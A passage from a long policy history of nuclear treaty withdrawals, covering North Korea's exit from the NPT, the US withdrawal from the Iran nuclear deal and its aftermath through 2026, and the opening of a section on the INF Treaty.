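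In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that prevented inspectors from working out whether it was the original fuel, as North Korea maintained, or whether the country had secretly replaced an earlier load and extracted plutonium from it. In June North Korea left the IAEA, but this did not end its duties under the NPT.

### The Agreed Framework

Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that month and persuaded Kim Il Sung to negotiate. Kim died on July 8, but his son's government continued the talks and signed the Agreed Framework with the United States on October 21, 1994. North Korea's only change of leader during the dispute was therefore followed by a new limit on its nuclear program rather than the end of an existing one.

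North Korea agreed to freeze its working reactor, two larger reactors under construction, the reprocessing plant and the fuel factory, and eventually to dismantle its reactors and related facilities. In exchange, according to NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear dangers, it was to get:

- two light-water reactors, with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, by 2003;
- 150,000 tons of heavy fuel oil by October 1995, then 500,000 tons a year until the first of the new reactors was finished;
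- formal American assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

Light-water reactors also make plutonium, but they are less suited to producing material for weapons than the type North Korea had built. An international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), was to supply the light-water reactors.

North Korea did not have to comply fully with its safeguards agreement until KEDO was ready to deliver the key nuclear parts of the first reactor, which put off the question of the missing plutonium for years. The Clinton administration accepted that delay to stop further production immediately. The Agreed Framework did stop it. Inspectors stayed at Yongbyon continuously, and the reactor remained shut for eight years.

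The Senate never voted on the Agreed Framework, and its legal form was unclear. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* describes it as an executive agreement, which would make it binding. But in their *Joint US-DPRK Press Statement* (1995), the United States and North Korea reaffirmed their "political commitments" to it, which suggests a weaker obligation.

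The Agreed Framework depended on money that the president did not control. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, written the day before the signing, Clinton (1994) promised Kim Jong Il to use the "full powers of my office" to see that North Korea got its reactors and fuel. But if the United States had to supply them itself, the promise was subject to congressional approval. Eighteen days after the signing, Republicans won control of both houses of Congress.

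The new Congress was highly skeptical of the deal, according to the Congressional Research Service. It had to appropriate about $30 million a year for the oil and for KEDO's running costs, and it later made the money conditional on presidential certifications of North Korea's behavior. Oil deliveries were often late. A treaty would have needed the same yearly appropriations, so the lack of a Senate vote did not cause these problems. Still, a Senate that had approved the deal by two-thirds might have funded it more readily.

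Congress had less to do with the delay to the reactors, which were worth far more. South Korea and Japan were to pay most of the reactors' estimated cost of $5 billion to $6 billion. In 1997 the Congressional Research Service expected the start of construction to depend as much on relations between the two Koreas as on anything else. KEDO poured the first concrete in August 2002, when the first reactor should have been about a year from completion.

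### From Bush's inauguration to the exit

George W. Bush, whose administration soon began withdrawing from the ABM Treaty, at first kept Clinton's agreement with North Korea. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, an internal American review concluded in June 2001 that the United States should seek improved implementation of the agreement. In practice, that meant asking North Korea to accept full inspections sooner.

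The IAEA had calculated in 2000 that verifying North Korea's original declaration would take three to four years. KEDO expected to deliver the first key nuclear parts in mid-2005, so verification had to begin by about mid-2002 to avoid delaying the reactors. North Korea refused even to discuss a program for this work. It had less reason to cooperate after January 2002, when Bush named it with Iran and Iraq as part of an "axis of evil."

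In October 2002 James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, went to Pyongyang and accused the North Koreans of secretly enriching uranium, another way to make material for bombs. The United States announced on October 16 that they had acknowledged the program, but North Korea later denied having done so. The IAEA asked North Korea for an explanation and got no reply.

KEDO's board decided on November 14 to stop the oil shipments, beginning with December's. On December 12 North Korea told the IAEA that it was ending the freeze because the oil had stopped. Ten days later it began cutting the agency's seals and disabling its cameras, and on December 27 it ordered the inspectors out. On January 10, 2003, eight weeks after the decision on the oil, it declared that it was leaving the NPT.

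In its withdrawal statement (KCNA, *Text of North Korea's Statement on NPT Withdrawal*, 2003), North Korea blamed the Bush administration by name and cited its inclusion in the "axis of evil," the end of the oil shipments and the latest resolution of the IAEA's board. It also denied that it intended to produce nuclear weapons.

A more hostile government in Seoul cannot have been the reason for North Korea's withdrawal. Kim Dae-jung, an opposition leader who won the South Korean presidency in 1997 and took office in 1998, sought better relations with the North and met Kim Jong Il in Pyongyang. In December 2002, three days before North Korea started cutting the seals, voters elected a candidate from Kim Dae-jung's party who promised to continue that policy.

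### A withdrawal with one day's notice

North Korea claimed that its withdrawal took effect on January 11. Its ambassador explained that the March 1993 notice had run for all but one day of the required three months before North Korea suspended it, so only one day remained once the suspension was lifted (United Nations, *Press Conference by Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, 2003).

This reading would defeat the purpose of the notice period, because any state could give notice once, suspend it at the last moment, and then leave overnight whenever it chose. It also fits badly with Article X's requirement that the notice describe the events behind it, because in 2003 North Korea complained mainly about events after 1993.

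Giving too little notice does not clearly make a withdrawal void. In *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, the legal scholar Kirgis (2003) concluded that North Korea had broken the notice requirement, but he read it as a promise to give notice, not as a condition for a valid withdrawal. The exit might then have taken effect at once, with North Korea owing compensation to any state that could show harm from the lack of warning. It might also have taken effect after three months, in April 2003. Article X left North Korea to judge whether it had grounds to withdraw. Customary law may require a state to make that judgment in good faith, but Kirgis notes that the NPT has no procedure for checking this.

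Nobody with authority has settled whether North Korea has legally left the treaty. The IAEA considers that it cannot do so, because it is not a party to the treaty. The members, the three depositary governments (Russia, Britain and the United States) and the Security Council have never issued an agreed statement on it. The UN's count of countries that have joined, which Kim (2026) reports as 191 in *Chinese Embassy reiterates support for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty regarding North Korea*, still includes North Korea.

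The ambiguity suits many governments. Accepting the exit would concede that a state can violate the treaty, get caught and then leave, while rejecting it would mean insisting on obligations they cannot enforce. The treaty's members also work by consensus, which they rarely reach. Their 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran has since threatened to leave too, so the ambiguity may matter again.

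### The Security Council, the sanctions and the arsenal

The IAEA's board referred North Korea to the Security Council on February 12, 2003. Whether or not the withdrawal was lawful, the Council could have declared the situation a threat to peace and imposed sanctions binding on every state. It discussed the matter on April 9, the day before a full three months' notice would have run out, and expressed "concern." China and Russia could veto anything stronger, and the United States had invaded Iraq three weeks earlier.

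The UN Security Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea exploded a nuclear device on October 9, 2006. Resolution 1718, adopted five days later, banned trade with North Korea in major weapons and in goods for its nuclear and missile programs, banned sales of luxury goods to it, and ordered states to freeze the assets of people and companies involved in those programs. It also demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal and return to the NPT. The demand for a retraction suggests that North Korea could still undo its exit by taking back the announcement, while the demand for a return suggests that it had already left.

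The response therefore took almost four years, and it was prompted by the test rather than the withdrawal. Later resolutions went much further, and by the end of 2017 the Security Council had banned North Korea's exports of coal, textiles and seafood and capped its oil imports. Enforcement has since weakened. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions.

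In September 2005, in talks with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea, North Korea agreed to give up its nuclear program in exchange for aid and security guarantees. In July 2007 it shut down Yongbyon and let inspectors return. In April 2009 it ended all cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the inspectors left and have not been back. Kim Jong Un, the founder's grandson, succeeded his father in 2011 and expanded the program.

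North Korea has carried out six nuclear tests, the most recent in September 2017, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that it had 60 warheads in January 2026, up from 50 a year earlier and 30 in 2023, and enough material for up to 90 (The Asia Business Daily, *President Lee*, 2026). Those 60 warheads are about half a percent of the world total of 12,187 given in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the institute's yearbook.

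Without inspectors in the country, these numbers are based on satellite images and assumptions about how much plutonium and enriched uranium its plants produce. *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (Jung, 2025) reports a South Korean think tank's estimate of up to 150. The arsenal is likely to keep growing. American military intelligence told Congress in April 2026 that North Korea was building another probable enrichment plant at Yongbyon (Congressional Research Service, *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs*). In September 2026 a North Korean vice foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that his country's nuclear status could never be reversed (The Korea Times, *Senior NK diplomat says nuclear status can never be reversed*, 2026).

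### Why North Korea left

One explanation is that North Korea always meant to build a bomb and left when it could no longer cheat from inside the treaty. The evidence of cheating is strong. In 1992, long before George W. Bush took office, the plutonium samples contradicted North Korea's declaration. The encyclopedia article *Agreed Framework* reports that Joel Wit, who coordinated the agreement at the State Department, recalled that the United States had known about cheating on uranium enrichment since 1998. In November 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall full of centrifuges, which removed any doubt that it could enrich uranium.

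The timing also fits this explanation. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal 15 days after the IAEA's board demanded the special inspection in 1993, and it left four days after the board demanded its cooperation in January 2003. A state that is cheating undetected has good reason to remain a member, because membership makes its program look peaceful, but exposure removes much of that benefit.

But if North Korea had a fixed plan to build a bomb, it is hard to explain why it kept its only working source of plutonium shut for the eight years in between. An analyst who had visited Pyongyang in May 1993 judged in the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book* that the two Kims had not yet decided between a deployed arsenal and a small nuclear option that they could trade for concessions. Their willingness to bargain in 1994 is consistent with that view.

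Others stress the loss of the Soviet Union as a patron. Moscow recognized South Korea in September 1990 and soon wanted hard currency for goods it had supplied on easy terms. China recognized the South in 1992. North Korea lost much of its fuel supply and could no longer count on Soviet protection against an American attack. These losses help explain why it wanted both oil and security assurances from Washington. They cannot explain how the program began, since North Korea started building the Yongbyon reactor in 1979 and the reprocessing plant around 1987. The Soviet collapse also doesn't explain why North Korea left the treaty in 2003, eleven years later.

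North Korea said it withdrew because the United States had reversed its policy. The timing is better evidence for this than the withdrawal statement. North Korea kept the freeze while the oil arrived, even when it came late, and ended the freeze within a month of the decision to stop the shipments. But Bush's first review had favored keeping the agreement, and work on the reactors continued for most of his first two years.

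The Clinton administration had responded to similar suspicions without ending the agreement. When American intelligence agencies suspected a secret underground nuclear site in 1998, Clinton's diplomats negotiated a visit, and the inspectors found an empty tunnel. In 2000 Clinton could not certify to Congress that North Korea was not seeking to enrich uranium, so he waived the requirement and continued the oil shipments. The evidence was stronger by 2002, and any president would have had to confront North Korea with it. But the Bush administration was more willing to let the agreement end. It gave up a working limit on plutonium in response to a uranium program whose progress was uncertain. By 2007 American intelligence officials expressed only moderate confidence that North Korea was still pursuing enrichment on a large scale.

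Plutonium proved a more urgent danger than enrichment. After expelling the inspectors, North Korea reprocessed the roughly 8,000 fuel rods it had unloaded in 1994 and stored under IAEA seal, and the device it tested in 2006 used plutonium. If the oil shipments had continued, North Korea would probably have stayed in the NPT for some years longer, with the rods still under seal, while secretly continuing its enrichment work. Its cheating made a crisis likely under any American president, but the change of government in Washington probably led it to leave sooner.

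## The United States leaves the Iran nuclear deal, 2018

On May 8, 2018, Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. A change of government explains this withdrawal better than it explains the end of the ABM Treaty. Hillary Clinton, Trump's opponent in 2016, had defended the Iran deal and promised to enforce it, whereas Al Gore had reserved the right to leave the ABM Treaty if Russia refused to amend it. An earlier change of government in Iran had helped make the deal possible.

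### Rouhani's election and the negotiations

Iran built much of its uranium enrichment program in secret. In 2006 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to cooperate with an investigation of undeclared activities. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and imposed sanctions when it refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran then negotiated on and off with the Council's five permanent members and Germany, but the talks had produced almost nothing by the spring of 2013.

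Iran's chief negotiator, Saeed Jalili, ran for president that June as an opponent of concessions. He lost badly to Hassan Rouhani, whom the BBC describes as a moderate. Rouhani had led the nuclear talks from 2003 to 2005, when Iran suspended enrichment, and he campaigned on ending the country's isolation. He took office in August 2013. On November 24 Iran and the six powers agreed on an interim deal that froze the most worrying parts of the program while they negotiated a longer-term one.

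The diplomacy began before Rouhani took office. American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman in 2012 and again in March 2013, while his predecessor, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, was still president. Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, had approved those contacts, and he made the final decisions on nuclear policy under every president. Sanctions had also cut Iran's oil exports roughly in half, which gave any government a reason to bargain. But Rouhani brought in negotiators who wanted an agreement, and they reached one in less than four months. If Jalili had become president instead, the same talks would probably have moved much more slowly, if at all.

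### What the deal limited

Iran and the six powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, or JCPOA, in Vienna on July 14, 2015. Its most important limits concerned enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. In natural uranium, about one atom in 140 is uranium-235. The ratio is one in 27 at 3.67 percent enrichment, a level suited to power reactors, and one in five at 20 percent. A bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90 percent, but reaching 20 percent takes roughly nine-tenths of the enrichment work.

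The deal therefore capped the level of enrichment, the amount of enriched uranium, and the number of centrifuges, the spinning machines that separate the isotopes. Together these determined the breakout time, which for Iran usually means the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal, American officials estimated it at two to three months. The limits were meant to keep it at a year or more for ten years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015).

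Most of the limits ran from January 16, 2016, when the IAEA verified that Iran had taken the first steps. The full text, in The Iran Primer's *The Final Deal* (2015), gives these durations:

| Provision | Level | Duration | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN snapback | Return of earlier UN sanctions | 10 years from October 2015 | October 2025 |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060, all of the oldest type | 10 years | January 2026 |
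| Enrichment level | 3.67 percent | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kilograms | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Enrichment at Fordow, an underground site | None | 15 years | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge parts | IAEA surveillance | 20 years | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate | IAEA surveillance | 25 years | January 2041 |

To meet these limits, Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, according to Senator Manchin's office, and got rid of about 98 percent of its enriched uranium. It also removed the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium for weapons, and filled the core with concrete.

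In return, the Security Council, the European Union and the United States lifted sanctions. The United States mainly lifted secondary sanctions, which penalize foreign companies for doing business with Iran.

### A deal without a Senate vote

Nobody signed the deal, and its text describes Iran's nuclear steps as "voluntary measures." The Obama and Trump administrations both treated it as a political commitment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal* (2018). John Kerry, Obama's secretary of state, told Congress in July 2015 that the deal wasn't a treaty because it had become impossible to get one through the Senate, where Republicans then held 54 of the 100 seats.

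On March 9, 2015, during the talks, 47 of those Republicans published an open letter to Iran's leaders. Tom Cotton, a new senator from Arkansas, drafted it. The senators warned that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen," and noted that Obama would leave office in January 2017 while many of them would remain for years. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, answered that revoking the agreement would violate international law. The senators had, if anything, understated the risk, because the deal was a political commitment, which a president can leave even more easily than an executive agreement.

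Iran went ahead anyway, but it had its response written into the agreement. The Obama administration promised not to reimpose the lifted sanctions, "consistent with the respective roles of the President and the Congress." In the same paragraph, Iran said it would treat their return as grounds to stop carrying out its own commitments "in whole or in part."

Congress did get a weaker kind of vote. Under the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which the Senate passed by 98 votes to 1 and Obama signed in May 2015, the president had to submit any nuclear agreement with Iran to Congress and could not lift sanctions set by statute during a review of up to 60 days. Congress could block the deal with a resolution of disapproval, but the president could veto the resolution, so opponents needed two-thirds of both houses to stop the deal, whereas supporters of a treaty would have needed two-thirds of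 the Senate to approve it. In September the House voted 269 to 162 against approving the deal, but 42 senators blocked a vote on the resolution of disapproval. The deal took effect although majorities in both houses opposed it.

The act also required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was fully carrying out the deal, and that continued sanctions relief was proportionate to what Iran had done and vital to American security. If the president did not certify all this, Congress had 60 days to restore sanctions under a fast procedure that the Senate minority could not block.

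Congress had allowed the president to waive the sanctions on Iran but had not repealed them, and the president had to renew the main waivers every 120 or 180 days. The United States would therefore stay in the Iran deal only as long as its president kept renewing the waivers, whereas a country stays in a treaty unless its government acts to leave.

It was less clear whether the exit would break international law. Six days after the deal was reached, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2231, which "calls upon" all states to support the deal. Lawyers disagree about whether that phrase makes a request or imposes a duty. In 1971 the International Court of Justice found similar words in another resolution binding, but it relied on their context. The Congressional Research Service found no clear answer for Resolution 2231. The dispute made little practical difference, because the United States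 could veto any Council attempt to enforce the resolution against it.

### From certification to exit

In March 2016, Trump told AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobby, that dismantling the deal would be his "number one priority." But once in office, he let his administration certify Iran's compliance in April and July 2017. Secretary of State Rex Tillerson, National Security Adviser H. R. McMaster, and Defense Secretary Jim Mattis all advised him to stay in the deal. Mattis told senators in early October that staying in served American security.

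On October 13, 2017, Trump refused to certify the deal. He mentioned some violations, such as Iran twice in 2016 holding slightly more than its allowance of 130 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors use. But his formal reason was that the sanctions relief was out of proportion to what Iran had given up. Congress then let its 60 days pass without restoring the sanctions. Even Ed Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who had opposed the deal in 2015, now wanted to enforce it.

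In January 2018 Trump renewed the waivers for what he called the last time and gave Britain, France and Germany until the next deadline, May 12, to help fix the deal. The three governments made progress with the State Department on missiles and inspections, but they would not agree to punish Iran for activities that the deal would permit once its limits expired. By the deadline, Trump had replaced Tillerson and McMaster with Mike Pompeo and John Bolton, who had both opposed the deal for years.

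On April 30 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented files that Israeli agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran. They contained new details about Iran's past weapons work, but the IAEA had already concluded in 2015 that the organized effort ended in 2003. Trump announced the exit eight days later. The next day Yukiya Amano, the head of the IAEA, confirmed that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments.

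Trump could leave the deal without anyone's approval. Congress had let the president decide whether to waive the sanctions, so he could also restore them alone. Sanctions on cars, metals and trade in dollars returned after 90 days, in August 2018, and those on oil, shipping and banking after 180 days, in November. The delay gave foreign companies time to wind up their business in Iran.

Trump's party would have pushed any Republican president toward leaving the deal. During the primaries, Ted Cruz and Marco Rubio had promised to end it on their first day in office, although Jeb Bush and John Kasich were more cautious. But Trump left almost 16 months into his term, after replacing two advisers who opposed leaving. A Republican who kept those advisers might have settled for the additions to the deal the Europeans were offering.

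### Sanctions and Iran's response

The remaining parties tried to preserve the deal. The EU updated a 1996 regulation that forbade European companies to obey certain American sanctions, and Britain, France and Germany set up a company to handle payments for trade with Iran. Neither measure helped much, because few large firms would risk their access to the American market. The French oil company Total gave up its gas project in Iran in August 2018. Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in the spring of 2018 to a small fraction of that a year later.

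Iran also sued the United States in the International Court of Justice under a 1955 friendship treaty. When the court ordered the United States in October 2018 to exempt food, medicine and civil aircraft parts from its sanctions, the Trump administration announced that it was leaving that treaty too.

Iran kept to the nuclear limits for a year after the United States left the deal. On May 8, 2019, Rouhani announced that Iran would begin dropping them in stages unless the other parties delivered the promised sanctions relief.

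| Date | What Iran did | What the deal allowed |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2019 | Exceeded the limit on its stock of enriched uranium | 300 kilograms |
| July 8, 2019 | Enriched to about 4.5 percent | 3.67 percent |
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow | None there |
| January 5, 2020 | Dropped all limits on centrifuge numbers | 5,060 enriching uranium |
| January 4, 2021 | Began enriching to 20 percent | 3.67 percent |
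| February 23, 2021 | Stopped applying the rules that let inspectors visit undeclared sites | Access under those rules |
| April 2021 | Began enriching to 60 percent | 3.67 percent |

Iran International, a broadcaster critical of Iran's government, describes the breaches as a response to Trump's exit and the return of sanctions, and the year Iran waited before breaching the deal supports this. But the exit alone does not explain the biggest steps. The January 2020 announcement came two days after an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful general. Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20 percent after the country's leading nuclear scientist was assassinated in November 2020. Iran began enriching to 60 percent days after an explosion, which it blamed on Israel, at Natanz, its main enrichment plant. Iran was also using its program to pressure Joe Biden, who succeeded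 Trump in January 2021. By early 2023, a senior Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days.

### The Vienna talks and the missing guarantee

Biden had promised to return to the deal if Iran did the same, and Rouhani also wanted to restore it. But Rouhani's term ended in August 2021, so the two presidents were in office together for little more than six months. Their governments spent the first 11 weeks of that time arguing over who should move first.

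According to The Iran Primer, six rounds of talks followed in Vienna between April 6 and June 20. The Iranians and Americans communicated through the other parties. The Biden administration offered "compliance for compliance," meaning that both countries would return to their commitments under the 2015 deal. Iran wanted the sanctions lifted before it reversed its breaches, and an assurance that the United States would not leave again.

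Abbas Araghchi, Iran's lead negotiator, made any return to the deal conditional on "guarantees that give us assurances" against another US exit and new sanctions (Bloomberg, 2021). According to the Lebanese outlet Sawt Beirut, an American official replied that the deal was a political understanding that every participant had a sovereign right to leave. The official said the administration would act in good faith, but that there was "no such thing as a guarantee."

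The official was right about American law. Biden could not turn the deal into a treaty, since his party held only 50 Senate seats. Even a treaty would not have met Iran's demand, because Bush had left the ABM Treaty on his own authority. A law forbidding the president to reimpose the sanctions would have been stronger, but Biden did not have the votes to pass one, and a later Congress could have repealed it.

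Ebrahim Raisi, a hardliner who had long attacked the West, won Iran's presidential election on June 18, 2021. The talks did not resume until November 29. In the meantime, the BBC reported, his government demanded that the United States admit fault, immediately lift all sanctions, and guarantee that no future president would abandon the deal alone.

At the end of October, Biden pledged in a joint statement with the leaders of Britain, France and Germany to stay in the deal as long as Iran complied, but the pledge covered only his own time in office. Days later, according to The Jerusalem Post, Ali Shamkhani, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, wrote that the American president was "lacking authority" to give guarantees and that the talks would fail if nothing changed.

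By February 2022 Iran was asking for less. Its foreign minister, Hossein Amirabdollahian, argued that Iranians could not accept a head of state's word after the US withdrawal in 2018. The Crisis Group reported his suggestion that parliaments or their speakers, including the US Congress, could at least declare their commitment to the deal in a political statement. Such a statement would have had no legal force, but it would have shown that both American parties meant to stay in the deal.

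Cruz and other Republican senators warned Biden that month that a future president would probably tear up any deal the Senate had not approved, perhaps as early as January 2025. In March, House Republican leaders insisted that a revived deal would be a new agreement, and that Biden could not present it as the one Congress had reviewed in 2015, according to Iran International's *Republicans Tell Blinken Not To Sign A Deal With Iran* (2022).

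Iran also looked for protection that did not depend on American politics. It wanted to store its advanced centrifuges in the country under IAEA seal, so it could restart them quickly after another American exit. But the faster Iran could restart them, the shorter its breakout time would be, and the other side mainly wanted the deal to keep that time long. Negotiators also discussed letting foreign companies finish their contracts if American sanctions returned. The 2015 text had given existing contracts this protection if UN sanctions returned, but it was American sanctions that had driven companies out.

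An unnamed analyst in Tehran told TRT World's *What's the holdup in Iran nuclear deal?* in August 2022 that Iranian leaders knew a guarantee was impossible and wanted to show their supporters that they had been tough. That may be true, but the lack of a guarantee was also a commercial problem. A company deciding whether to build a refinery in Iran would consider who might be US president in 2025, and without such investment Iran would gain mostly from selling more oil. The Atlantic Council's *Iran offers less for more as Vienna talks stall* accepted that no administration could guarantee what its successor would do, but argued that even a few years of sanctions relief were worth having.

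Other disputes helped end the talks. In March 2022, when a text was nearly ready, Russia demanded that Western sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine not affect its trade with Iran. The United States then refused to take Iran's Revolutionary Guards off its list of terrorist organizations. In August, the EU circulated what it called a final text. Iran responded by asking for stronger guarantees and an end to an IAEA investigation into traces of uranium at undeclared sites. That autumn, Iran violently suppressed mass protests and supplied drones to Russia, and in November a member of the public filmed Biden saying the deal was dead.

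The missing guarantee was therefore one obstacle among several, but Iran's fear proved justified. Trump won the 2024 election and restored his policy of "maximum pressure" on February 4, 2025, two weeks after taking office. A deal revived in 2022 would have been less than three years old when he returned.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the snapback

Trump also opened talks of his own in April 2025, but they stalled over whether Iran would be allowed to enrich uranium at all. On June 12 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, mainly over the undeclared sites, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. American forces struck Natanz, Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan on June 22, and a ceasefire took hold two days later.

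The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the war began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). By the agency's usual measure, that is enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriches it further. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency and kept inspectors away from the bombed sites.

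Britain, France and Germany still had one strong measure, the snapback, which could restore the old UN sanctions. Under the deal, a participant that believed Iran was violating it first took the complaint to a commission of all the parties, and could then involve foreign ministers or a small advisory board. These steps took about 35 days. If the complaint remained unresolved, the participant could notify the Security Council, which had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If the Council did not pass one, the sanctions returned. Russia and China could not save the relief with a veto, because it would lapse unless the Council voted to keep it.

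The first Trump administration had tried to use the snapback in August 2020, but 13 of the Security Council's 15 members objected, most of them arguing that the United States had lost the right to do so when it left the deal. By leaving, Trump had given up the easiest way to restore international sanctions.

The three European governments had stayed in the deal, so they could still use snapback. They notified the Security Council on August 28, 2025, and offered a delay if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On September 19, a resolution to continue the sanctions relief received four of the nine votes it needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on September 27. The Europeans hurried largely because their right to use snapback would have expired on October 18. Russia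 and China have rejected the snapback as invalid, so the restored sanctions are weaker in practice than the ones that led Iran to negotiate in 2013.

### War in 2026 and Iran's place in the NPT

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, during new nuclear talks. Iran struck targets in the Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on April 8, and on June 17 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum to end the war.

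In the memorandum, Iran repeated its promise never to develop nuclear weapons and agreed, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). The United States committed to ending all its sanctions on Iran. The two governments left the question of enrichment to a final deal that they were to negotiate within 60 days. Fighting resumed two weeks after the memorandum was announced.

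The United States and Iran had no final deal by the autumn. In October an Iranian official called the American answer to Iran's latest proposal "INADEQUATE," and both governments threatened to escalate, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Iran Threaten Escalation as Diplomacy Stalls* (2026). On November 12 Trump wrote that the United States did not need a deal.

The IAEA still cannot check the uranium. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has let inspectors visit some undamaged sites, including its power reactor at Bushehr, but none of the bombed ones since June 2025. In November the agency noted regular vehicle traffic near the tunnels at Isfahan where it believes Iran is storing the material, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). On September 9 its board had voted 23 to 3 to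 report Iran to the Security Council, but Russia and China opposed the move and can veto any new penalty.

Iran remains in the NPT and has not given notice of withdrawal. On September 20, 2026, a member of parliament introduced an urgent bill to leave, arguing that after two attacks, membership had brought Iran nothing but harm. Another member replied that higher officials had directed that Iran stay. He also thought a state should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, and warned that even debating withdrawal could be damaging, according to the Egyptian news site Vetogate's *Iranian Parliamentary Proposal to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026).

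A senior member of Iran's parliament told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that by late November parliament had several bills on leaving the NPT ready and was waiting for the leadership to decide (*Iran Has Prepared Several Bills on Leaving the NPT, Deputy Says*, 2026). Melnikova points out in *Do Not Expect Iran to Leave the NPT Soon* (2026) that Russia and China do not support an exit. Iran depends on their votes in the Security Council, so their opposition probably restrains it more than anything in the treaty does.

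### The case for leaving and the reply

The critics' best argument was about when the deal's limits expired. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, warned that Iran could start stockpiling advanced centrifuges from the eighth year and would have a "surge capacity" as soon as the first limits ended. Until those limits ended, Iran had to build most of these centrifuges without rotors, the parts that spin, and keep them under IAEA monitoring, which would have delayed the danger somewhat. But Obama conceded in April 2015 that the breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about 13 years. Critics concluded that Iran could comply fully with the deal and still end up close to a bomb, with a richer economy and no sanctions.

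They also objected that the deal did not restrict Iran's ballistic missiles or its support for armed groups such as Hezbollah in Lebanon. Resolution 2231 only called on Iran to avoid work on missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons, and Iran continued its missile tests. Sanctions relief gave the government more money to spend on missiles and armed groups.

Defenders replied that a nuclear deal should be judged by its effect on nuclear weapons, and that Iran with missiles and a bomb would be worse than Iran with missiles alone. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) faults Trump for leaving an effective agreement without a workable alternative, even though Iran was complying. The association has long favored the deal, but the dates support its criticism. Iran enriched uranium to 60 percent in April 2021, almost ten years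 before the deal would have let it go above 3.67 percent. Pompeo demanded in May 2018 that Iran end enrichment, stop developing nuclear-capable missiles and withdraw from Syria. More than eight years later, the United States had no agreement in force that limited Iranian enrichment.

Supporters of the June 2025 strikes can answer that the bombing halted enrichment, which the deal never did. The association accepts that the strikes set the program back, but points out that key materials and equipment survived. Inspectors now cannot locate a stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium that is larger than the 300 kilograms of far less enriched uranium they could account for before the exit.

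The critics were right that the deal postponed the problem. Its cap on centrifuges would have expired in January 2026, and whoever was president then would have had to negotiate an extension or accept a shorter breakout time. But inspectors would still have been in place, and European governments would not have spent years trying to work around American sanctions. Trump gave up those advantages in 2018, when the first important nuclear limits were still more than five years from expiring.

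## The United States and Russia leave the INF Treaty, 2014–2025

In July 2014 Barack Obama's administration publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the INF Treaty, but it stayed in the treaty. Donald Trump's administration announced in October 2018 that it would leave, gave notice in February 2019 and left on August 2. Both administrations faced the same Russian violation, so their responses show more directly than the Iran deal how much a change of government matters. The comparison is imperfect because Russia deployed the missile in the meantime and Trump kept the treaty for most of his first two years.

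### What the treaty banned

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. It covered ballistic missiles, which coast to their targets on a high arc, and cruise missiles, which fly like small unmanned aircraft. It did not restrict missiles launched from ships or aircraft.

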